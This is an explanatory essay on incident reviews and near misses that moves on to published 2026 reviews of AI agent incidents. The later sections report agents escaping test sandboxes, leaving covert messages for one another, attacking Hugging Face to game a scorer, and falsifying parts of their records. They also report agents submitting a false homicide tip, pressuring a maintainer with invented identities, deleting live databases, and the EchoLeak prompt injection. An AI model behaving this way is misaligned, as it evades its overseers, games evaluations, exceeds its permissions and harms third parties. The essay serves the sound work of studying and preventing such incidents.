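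The students knew everything relevant that the physician had known, so the death gave them no new information about the quality of the decision. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, students rated the decision 0.70 points higher on average when it succeeded. They favored the decision with the good outcome in 44% of the paired ratings and the one with the bad outcome in 9%. The rest were ties, partly because many students remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design may have understated the bias. People in Baron and Hershey's studies who were asked whether outcomes should count said no.

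Twenty students is a very small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a preregistered replication with 692 people, in which outcomes affected how people judged the quality of decisions.

When a reviewer knows little about what the decision-maker knew, the outcome is a reasonable clue to the quality of the decision. If a shuttle explodes and nothing else is known, a bad decision is a sensible first guess. Baron and Hershey's argument implies that the outcome should count for less as a team recovers more of the information available at the time. Suppose two engineers read the same screen and approve the same request from an agent, but only one approval leads to a loss. The team should judge both approvals alike. If the screen hid the danger, the team has found a fault that affects everyone who uses that screen.

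### When a lucky escape looks like a success

Outcome bias can also lead people to judge a dangerous decision too favorably because it happened to turn out well. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager much like the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from the failed manager's.

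A second set of studies tested what people do after a near miss. Screenshots published by Dillon and Tinsley show that in one study, two groups saw the same data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Across these studies, people with near-miss information chose riskier options than people without it.

They felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This makes the effect hard to spot in a team's paperwork, because a risk register may still list the same probability as last month while the engineers behave as though the risk had fallen.

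Feeling a little safer after an escape is not always irrational, and a made-up example shows where the mistake comes in. Suppose an agent tries to delete a live database and the request happens to time out. The team doesn't know whether its setup is sound or unsound and considers the two equally likely. The chances for any one run are:

| Result of a run | Sound setup | Unsound setup |
|---|---|---|
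| Disaster | 1% | 20% |
| Near miss | 5% | 40% |
| Nothing unusual | 94% | 40% |

Before the event, the team should put the chance of disaster on the next run at 10.5%, the average of 1% and 20%. What it should believe afterwards depends on how it describes the event:

1. If it records only that no disaster occurred, the result fits a sound setup slightly better (99% against 80%). The probability that the setup is unsound falls from 50% to about 45%, and the chance of disaster falls to 9.5%.
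2. If it records that a near miss occurred, the result fits an unsound setup far better (40% against 5%). The probability that the setup is unsound rises to 89%, and the chance of disaster rises to 17.9%.

Both calculations are correct, but the first leaves out most of what the team saw, as does a log entry that reads "no customer impact".

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that how a near miss is described also changes what people choose. People who interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while those who could see it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern held across levels of expertise and for decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

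Dillon and Tinsley studied hurricanes again in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), which suggests a reason. People who read about an earlier escape with no visible damage became more optimistic and took less protective action, though their general willingness to take risks did not change. People who read about an escape with clear signs of harm did not become less cautious in the same way.

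Most of these participants made choices about imaginary hazards, so the size of the effect in a working team is unknown. But a team can counter it with one sentence, by writing "the agent would have deleted the live database if the request had not timed out" instead of "the deletion failed and no data was lost".

A useful review also covers what stopped the harm and whether it would do so again. The experiments concern near misses in which chance prevented the harm. If a permission check blocked a deletion, the outcome was not purely luck, but the team still needs to know why the agent attempted the deletion and whether another route lacks the check. At Railway, the dashboard delayed deletions but the API did not at the time, so a rescue by the dashboard's delay would not have shown whether deletions through the API were safe.

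A little evidence from South Carolina suggests that teams can treat every near miss as almost a disaster without making people stop listening. Residents had evacuated unnecessarily for Hurricane Bertha, but that played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached, according to an article on PreventionWeb. Evacuations are rare, though, and an engineer who gets ten alarms a day may well react differently.

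### Learning from failure in rocket launches and operating theatres

A well-known example from NASA shows how much less scrutiny a near miss can get than a disaster. In 2002 insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated very little. The next year foam broke off Columbia, and the shuttle was destroyed, killing its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

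The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) summarises a 2010 study by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai of more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success, though they did not rule it out in other settings. They estimated that after a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success.

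These figures need more caution than they usually get. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that the usual statistical method, which predicts each result from the numbers of earlier successes and earlier failures, can find learning where there is none. The paper lists Madsen and Desai's study among those that used a similar model. If a random sequence of launches is cut after every failure, each complete piece is a run of successes that ends in a failure. Within each piece, the risk therefore seems to rise as successes accumulate, and the model attributes the apparent drop afterward to the failures.

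To test this, the researchers generated 1,000 sets of random results in which nobody could learn anything. When they applied the usual method, most sets showed statistically significant "learning". They then examined nearly 112,000 liver transplants in the United States with a method that avoids the problem. After a patient had died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same centre was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day, on a base of just over 1%.

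Organisations may still learn from failure despite this result. The next transplant came less than nine days later on average, which is too soon for a new procedure or better equipment, and some of the deaths may have had nothing to do with mistakes. The rocket study's conclusion may also be right. But the evidence that "organisations remember failures far better than successes" is weaker than the precise percentages make it seem, and a team can't assume that it will learn from an incident without further effort.

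### Airlines and unrecognised near misses

Using US airline data from 1990 to 2007, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) found in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* that airlines improved after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. Airlines also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warnings of serious danger.

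According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from near misses that fell into a recognised category known to have caused accidents. This is a problem for teams that run AI agents, because agents fail in new ways that often have no category yet.

Georgetown University's account uses Southwest Flight 1455 to illustrate the danger of taking earlier successes as proof that a practice works. In March 2000 the plane landed at Burbank, California, after a steep, fast approach, went through a metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Pilots had used that kind of approach before without trouble, although the runway was short for a Boeing 737.

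### What confidential reporting protects

Aviation has a system for collecting reports of near misses that only the people involved would otherwise know about. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), first tried to run such a system in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union argued that the regulator could not be the one to receive the reports, and NASA has received them instead since 1976.

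According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System screen each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then removes everything that could identify the people involved, returns the strip with the reporter's name to them as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. The FAA pays for the system but may not ask who reported what.

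Reporters also get limited protection from punishment. If the FAA finds that someone broke a rule, it imposes no fine or suspension as long as the violation was inadvertent, the person filed a report within ten days, and they had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. This resembles just culture, with limits published in advance and reports going to someone who cannot punish the reporter.

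A drawback of the design is that nobody can return to the reporter years later with another question. It would also be hard to copy in a small company, because removing the name from a report protects nobody if only one engineer was on call. Such a company can still separate the roles by sending reports to someone who does not set the reporter's pay.

NASA's system sends alerts to people who have the power to fix problems, but it cannot fix them itself. By the end of 2023 it had issued 7,436 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports.

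### Why report counts are not rates

Like the hospital error counts, the number of reports depends on how much people disclose, but it also depends on how much activity there is:

reports = amount of activity × events per unit of activity × share of events that people report

Changes in the number of incident reports don't reliably show changes in safety. NASA's aviation safety reporting system received about 400 reports a month when it began and 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. Reports fell by 39% from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop is little evidence that the average flight was safer. The FAA advises against using the reports to establish trends or how common different events are. Reporting varies between groups, most reports are not verified, and even senior pilots misjudge things like how far an aircraft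 dropped in turbulence. The FAA recommends using the reports to identify hazards, for which a single good report can be enough.

With automatic monitoring, the number of near misses recorded no longer depends on the share that people report, but it still depends on the amount of activity. Georgetown University's article gives one month of data from equipment that tracked aircraft on the ground at four airports. The equipment recorded each time two aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision. The last column divides these events by the number of aircraft interactions.

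| Airport | Near collisions | Interactions | Per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had the most near collisions and Memphis the fewest, but the rate in Memphis was almost four times Atlanta's. The Memphis rate is very uncertain because it is based on only five events. The article's own comparison of Atlanta and Minneapolis also seems unreliable. It puts near collisions in Atlanta 31% higher, although on these figures Atlanta's rate is about 11% lower.

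An agent's blocked deletions are best measured per run in which it could have done damage. Ten in 500 such runs are more worrying than 20 in 5,000.

### Strong and weak corrective actions

Hospitals often investigate a serious error with a root cause analysis, which traces the event back to the conditions behind it. Safety specialists rank the resulting actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. Strong actions change the system so that the error is difficult or impossible, for example by redesigning equipment or forcing a check before the next step. Weak actions, such as retraining and reminders, rely on people being more careful within the same system.

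| Strength | Example after an agent deletes live data | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Give agents tokens that cannot delete live data | Someone restores the permission |
| Intermediate | Require a second person to approve deletions | Approvers stop reading the requests |
| Weak | Send engineers a reminder, or add a warning to the agent's instructions | People forget, or the agent disregards the warning |

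Some arithmetic shows why reliance on care is risky. Suppose that after retraining, engineers catch 95% of an agent's dangerous requests, and the agent makes 40 of them a year. If each catch is independent, the chance that at least one request gets through during the year is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

A token that cannot delete live data stops all 40, as long as the agent has no other way in.

The ranking is a guide to durability, not a measure of results. A strong action aimed at the wrong cause achieves nothing, and a forced check that appears too often trains people to click through it. Retraining can be the right response when the problem is that people didn't know something. But a review whose only actions are a reminder and a training session has probably left the hazard in place.

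Many fixes fall between the extremes. After NASA relayed a warning about a confusing taxiway area at Los Angeles airport, the airport planned to enlarge the painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. This would make the mistake less likely, but it would still rely on a pilot seeing the paint.

### When reviews become a ritual

A good list of actions is useless if nobody carries it out. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the army's Combat Training Centre found that its after-action reviews had become "more like rituals". Units held them without being sure why. Facilitators and soldiers were dissatisfied, the sessions tended towards instruction, and their outcomes were weak and poorly defined.

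The centre responded by redesigning the review to focus on its output. A team now picks at most three things to keep and three to improve. Each improvement needs a specific fix, a deadline and a person responsible. The main review happens two thirds to three quarters of the way through an exercise, because soldiers were distracted at the end and had no chance to try the changes. For large exercises, the centre recommends a check four to six weeks after the final review to see what the unit has done.

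The people who designed the new process wrote this account, and it gives no figures on how many fixes units completed before or after it was introduced. The diagnosis is still useful because the same decline could happen in any organisation that requires a review after every incident. In English healthcare, a review can replace an investigation, so its list of actions may be the only one an incident produces.

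The Australian advice to choose only fixes within the team's own control keeps a unit from spending the session on what headquarters should do. It fits AI agents badly, because the strongest fix for an agent failure is often someone else's to make, as Railway's deletion delay was. A team in PocketOS's position needs one list of changes it will make itself and another of requests to outside companies, each with a named person to follow up. NASA's alerts do a similar job for pilots, who can't fix problems such as taxiway markings themselves.

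Completing an action also does not show that it worked. If an organisation has had one serious incident a year on average, it has a 61% chance of getting through the next six months without one even if nothing has improved (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61). Six months without an incident is therefore poor evidence that the change worked. Testing the change directly is faster and more informative. For example, a team can give the agent its old task in a copy of the system and check that the new token does not allow the deletion.

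## Published reviews of AI agent incidents

Few organisations that run AI agents publish their reviews, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they act on what they learn. The most detailed published reviews date from the second half of 2026 and are case reports, each describing one incident or a handful, with no comparison group. They can show that an incident happened and how reviewers found out, but not how often such incidents happen. None of the organisations below measured whether its review improved later performance.

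Most of the cases come from testing and internal use, where developers often switch off safeguards to see what a model can do. Most of the reviews are closer to investigations than debriefs, but they show how much work it can take to find out what an agent did.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many instead found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

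OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They had agreed seven questions with the company:

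1. Which models took part, and were they intended for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their key actions, in order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did separate agents collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. A debrief is meant to establish what to change, but together the questions cover only what happened and part of why.

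The investigation traced the attack to a fault in the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, and agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce any flag. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to reject flags obtained that way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

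Early accounts gave a different motive. Shortly after the disclosure, The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that the agents had wanted to steal the test's solutions. That was a natural first guess, but a team acting on it might have hidden the solutions better and left the impossible tasks in place.

### What the return visits changed

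The original plan was for two days on site at the end of July. Wijk and colleagues began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. About 200 more arrived during the visit, and the full record of the message board came late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. This time they worked out roughly when events had occurred and began matching messages to the agents that had written them. The matching suggested that their transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI checked and estimated the share at about 30%. For the last visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied a much larger set of transcripts, which it had selected by searching for agents that used the message board.

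Without the extra visits, the investigators would have had to describe the attack from less than a third of the activity. The additional records also let them correct some mistakes. They had assumed that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the messages, was a project stage, but it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. They didn't learn until the August visits that agents had falsified small parts of some records, which affected about 7% of the transcripts.

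The lesson for a team holding its own debrief is to treat the first account as a draft and arrange another session for when the missing records arrive. The investigators needed each round of analysis to learn what to ask for next.

### Gaps in the record

To check how much was still missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and had an AI system search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. The investigators concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the message board.

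With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval around 93% runs from about 86% to 97%. The method also starts from messages, so it can't detect an agent that joined the attack without posting any. It is still a good check, and a small company could copy it with little work. After an agent has changed a system, the team can list some of the changes, such as deleted files and altered settings, and look for the command behind each one in the transcript. If several commands are missing, the team doesn't have the whole record.

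The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI stated that it could not reconstruct them within the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent saw the clock. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Most of the checks came from stretches with many known times, so they are weak evidence of accuracy in stretches with few. Estimates like these are good enough to follow an attack that lasted several days, but they may not show which of two agents acted first.

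A more serious gap was that the investigators could not run the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't run it either. Nobody could therefore replay the test with only solvable tasks, or with an explicit option to give up, to see whether the agents still cheated. That would have been the most direct way to answer the seventh question.

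OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It withheld some context about how the main model was trained and used. It also allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest of the more than 100 in the private version. They state that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

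### AI systems as readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time. The investigators used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model, for most of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues spot-checked what they could but had to rely on much of the rest. They had AI systems search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, but ran out of time to read much of the analysis for three of them.

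The investigators describe three problems with their AI readers. The readers made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent's transcript they were reading, which may have made the agents seem more reasonable or impressive than they were. Finally, the readers might have lied, a particular concern because about 5% of the agents in the incident were also GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have noticed them.

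They believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But they had no realistic alternative with that much material and six days. A company with one agent and one transcript usually has an alternative, because somebody can read the decisive part in an afternoon.

### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. It covers two subjects that were out of scope for the outside investigators: the months before the attack and the company's response. The history that OpenAI gives in its technical report includes several earlier chances to intervene:

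- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- **27 June.** A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July.** After agents had knocked out an internal software service, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They closed the known routes and revoked the agents' credentials.
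- **7 July.** The tests resumed. A day later, agents had a new message board.

The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary for a wider audience, says that the message board's existence was not apparent to the leaders responsible for the July response. The technical report acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Fischhoff's experiments showed that warnings look clearer once people know the outcome, but somebody had already seen the message board in May, so the failure was at least partly one of communication.

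A debrief could have started from that point by asking who knew about the message board in May, whom they told, and what the on-call staff thought they were looking at in June. OpenAI writes that it is still reviewing how it detects and responds to such incidents. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine OpenAI's response, so no independent reviewer has reported on how its staff handled the incident.

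OpenAI offers unusually specific evidence about the role of the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The comparison doesn't separate impossible tasks from very hard ones, but most case reports have no comparison within the incident.

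The two reports differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues put more weight on tricking the scorer. The evidence is compatible with both views. An AI system classified 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

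After the incident, OpenAI stopped using ExploitGym, shut down the main model and restricted its test systems' internet access. It also promised to do much more monitoring of agents' reasoning. The company ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on some of the transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

This kind of check takes little effort and is worth doing, but it doesn't show how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged, or whether anyone would have acted on the warnings. In June, an alert went off and people investigated it, but the test continued.

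OpenAI also did not publish the prompt it had given the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Forlini adds that OpenAI's review was almost all text, while Hugging Face's earlier review contained code and evidence from its systems. The outside investigators partly make up for the missing prompt by reporting that its instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

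### The dispute over independence

Critics of the outside investigation object that OpenAI controlled too much of it. The company set the dates it covered, held the data and could remove non-public material from the text. Some want investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial freedom as US air-crash investigators, required by law if companies won't grant it voluntarily.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again. This concern affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free computing credits. They revised the report's emphasis and tone, among other things, after feedback from OpenAI.

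The investigators defend the arrangement by arguing that repeated access greatly strengthened the findings and that the exercise sets an excellent precedent. The history of the drafts supports the claim about access. When the investigators reported that their data were incomplete, OpenAI let them return and eventually provided most of what they had asked for. An investigator with no relationship to the company might have received nothing.

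METR's own proposal from July, as The Decoder summarises it, sets out what a thorough investigation would need. The August investigation had only some of it.

| Access METR proposed | Access in the August investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or working environments | About 1,300 transcripts, some with parts missing |
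| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

The report is best read as an independent account of what the agents did. It isn't an independent assessment of how OpenAI managed them, and it isn't presented as one. Compulsory access might work better if it made companies share more, but they might respond by writing less down.

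Outsiders can also find evidence without any access. Fortune (2026) reported in September that independent researchers had traced the agents to more websites. One was a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, which agents had edited nearly 30 times from May to July, adding links that other agents could use in their tasks. On text-sharing sites, agents had exchanged more than 100 messages about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa. When an agent has reached other people's systems, its operator cannot select or redact the evidence in those people's logs.

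### Anthropic's searches and the false police tip

In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 old transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it thought its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The outside review by METR helped because staff discovered the gap in August while assembling files for it.

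Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to test the search well, since a method that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20.

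All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests and the connection was live. As at OpenAI, human error in the test setup was part of the cause.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less severe behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request, which makes the cases harder for outsiders to assess.

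In the best-documented case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

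The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to the dates in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A monitor that caught the submission the same day could have shortened the delay by more than two months, whereas a faster reporting procedure would have shortened it by nine days at most.

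The instructions are the other obvious subject for a review. They prohibited Claude from logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Whoever wrote them was presumably thinking of damage to websites, not false statements to a murder inquiry. A debrief could establish what the writer intended and whether other lists of forbidden actions have the same gap.

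Anthropic describes the real-world impact of its October cases as minimal. This is a fair description of the outcome, since the tip, which contained an invented witness statement, was marked as spam and never reached investigators. But research on near misses suggests that it would prompt more caution to say that detectives would have received the statement if the tip had not been marked as spam.

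Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing its training, but removing access is the stronger action because it doesn't depend on the model behaving well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further safeguard the company has built. When a classifier detects that a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet, the safeguard blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

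### The UK institute's review of its own test

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a review of its own failure, which it had discovered a week earlier. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, who refused.

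The behaviour started on 25 July, but the institute's security team did not notice the unusual traffic until 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, which came from general security monitoring because nothing was monitoring the test itself as it ran.

AISI acknowledges its own part in the incident. It had deliberately left internet access open, and writes that this risk had been acceptable with earlier models but that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Practices commonly become dangerous this way, as with the steep landings at Burbank, which had worked until one failed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by permitted means. But AISI notes that agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

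Faulty or impossible tasks appear in both AISI's and OpenAI's reviews, so it makes sense to check for them. The case reports can't show how dangerous such tasks are in general, because nobody publishes reports on impossible tasks that agents gave up on.

The figures for individual models also require caution because the runs were not independent. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). One agent had left accounts, files and instructions on the internet that later agents found and reused, so a single early misstep may have raised the total.

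AISI is adding live monitoring, tighter network controls and checks that each task can be solved as intended. It also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. In October Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside a further report on AISI's website, so the tester and the model's developer have each published an account of the same event. A company that buys an agent could do this on a smaller scale by asking its supplier to read the same transcript and write its own explanation.

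### How long it took to notice

In each of these cases the operator had some record of the behaviour before it realised that anything was wrong.

| Incident | Behaviour began | Operator noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions in AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
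| Fourth unauthorised access by Claude | January | August | About 7 months |

The delays matter for a debrief because people forget. An engineer can probably still explain why they left a connection open three days later, but after seven months the team will have little besides the records, and the people who configured the test may have moved on. These four cases are also the ones that somebody eventually noticed, so they probably understate the typical delay.

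Counts of incidents have the same weakness. Fortune's article on the police tip mentions six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour that OpenAI disclosed in September, and The Decoder cites 44 incidents that METR documented across four major developers. Such lists are useful for finding cases to study, but they don't show which company's agents are safest, because the totals depend partly on how much was searched. Anthropic's rose from three to four when its staff found more files to search.

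### Accounts from organisations with agents in use

Accounts of damage by agents in ordinary commercial use are shorter and tend to begin with a public complaint. After Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025, the customer, Jason Lemkin, described the events on social media as they happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded publicly, and Fortune reported at the time that the company had introduced automatic separation of test and live databases and begun work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is a strong corrective action because it protects customers who have never heard of the incident.

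After the PocketOS deletion, Jer Crane and Railway each published an account. At first, Crane could see mainly his own configuration and the agent's apology, while Railway could see its own systems, including the surviving backups. A joint debrief in the first few days might have reduced PocketOS's alarm about the backups.

In both cases the supplier made the most important change (Railway extended the deletion delay) after a customer had complained to a large audience. Most customers have no such audience, so a firm with a less dramatic failure will probably have to send its supplier a specific request, attach the relevant part of the transcript, and keep asking.

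These accounts also contain little about what the overseeing teams believed beforehand. Crane's remark that he thought his company was protected is an exception, and other customers can use it to ask why they believe they are protected. TV4 attributed the loss of its series only to "the human factor", which is much less useful. Another broadcaster would need to know which permission was too broad, who could have narrowed it and why nobody did.

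## Tests of what agent records, agents' explanations and AI reviewers can establish

To answer the kind of question that TV4 left open, a team needs the right records and needs to know how far to trust them. Researchers have begun to test which records help and how reliable they are. So far, full logs look more dependable than anything the agent or another AI system writes about them.

### Three kinds of cause

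Ezell and colleagues borrow a method from aviation, where analysts treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes that runs from an organisation's routines to one person's slip. Their version for AI agents has three groups of causes:

- **System factors** exist before the task begins. They include training data, learning methods, the scaffolding and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.
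- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information reached it.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose a poor course of action or carry out a good one badly.

"Cognitive" is only a label for these flaws, and Ezell and colleagues do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

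An invented failure shows how agent records, agents' explanations and AI reviewers fit together. A shop's AI support agent refunded the same order twice. Before the second refund, it tried to look up earlier payments, but the lookup tool had reached its hourly limit and returned an error. The scaffolding converted the error into an empty list. The agent wrote "no earlier refunds" and issued the second refund.

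| Type of cause | In this failure | Record that would confirm it | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding turned an error into an empty list | The tool's raw reply, next to the text the model received | Pass errors on to the model |
| Contextual | The lookup tool had an hourly limit, and nothing limited refunds | The tool's error log and the agent's permissions | Make the payment system reject a second refund |
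| Cognitive | The agent treated missing information as proof that there had been no refund | The transcript | Tell the agent to stop if a lookup returns nothing |

Reviewers who had only the agent's output would probably conclude that the agent had made up the claim about earlier refunds. If they also had its input, they would see the empty list and find the claim more understandable. They would need the tool's raw reply to discover the fault in the scaffolding.

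The missing evidence can matter just as much in real cases. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its users' email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public accounts don't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's own or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might prevent the first failure but would do little to prevent the second.

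### Records worth keeping

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep a complete log of the inputs and outputs of the model and each part of the scaffolding, with timestamps and identifiers. Developers and deployers should also record the exact version of the model and the system around it, a history of changes, and settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output. For each tool, they should record its version, what it let the agent do, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use. Much of this is sensitive, so an incident report might include a redacted version, with the full one available to investigators.

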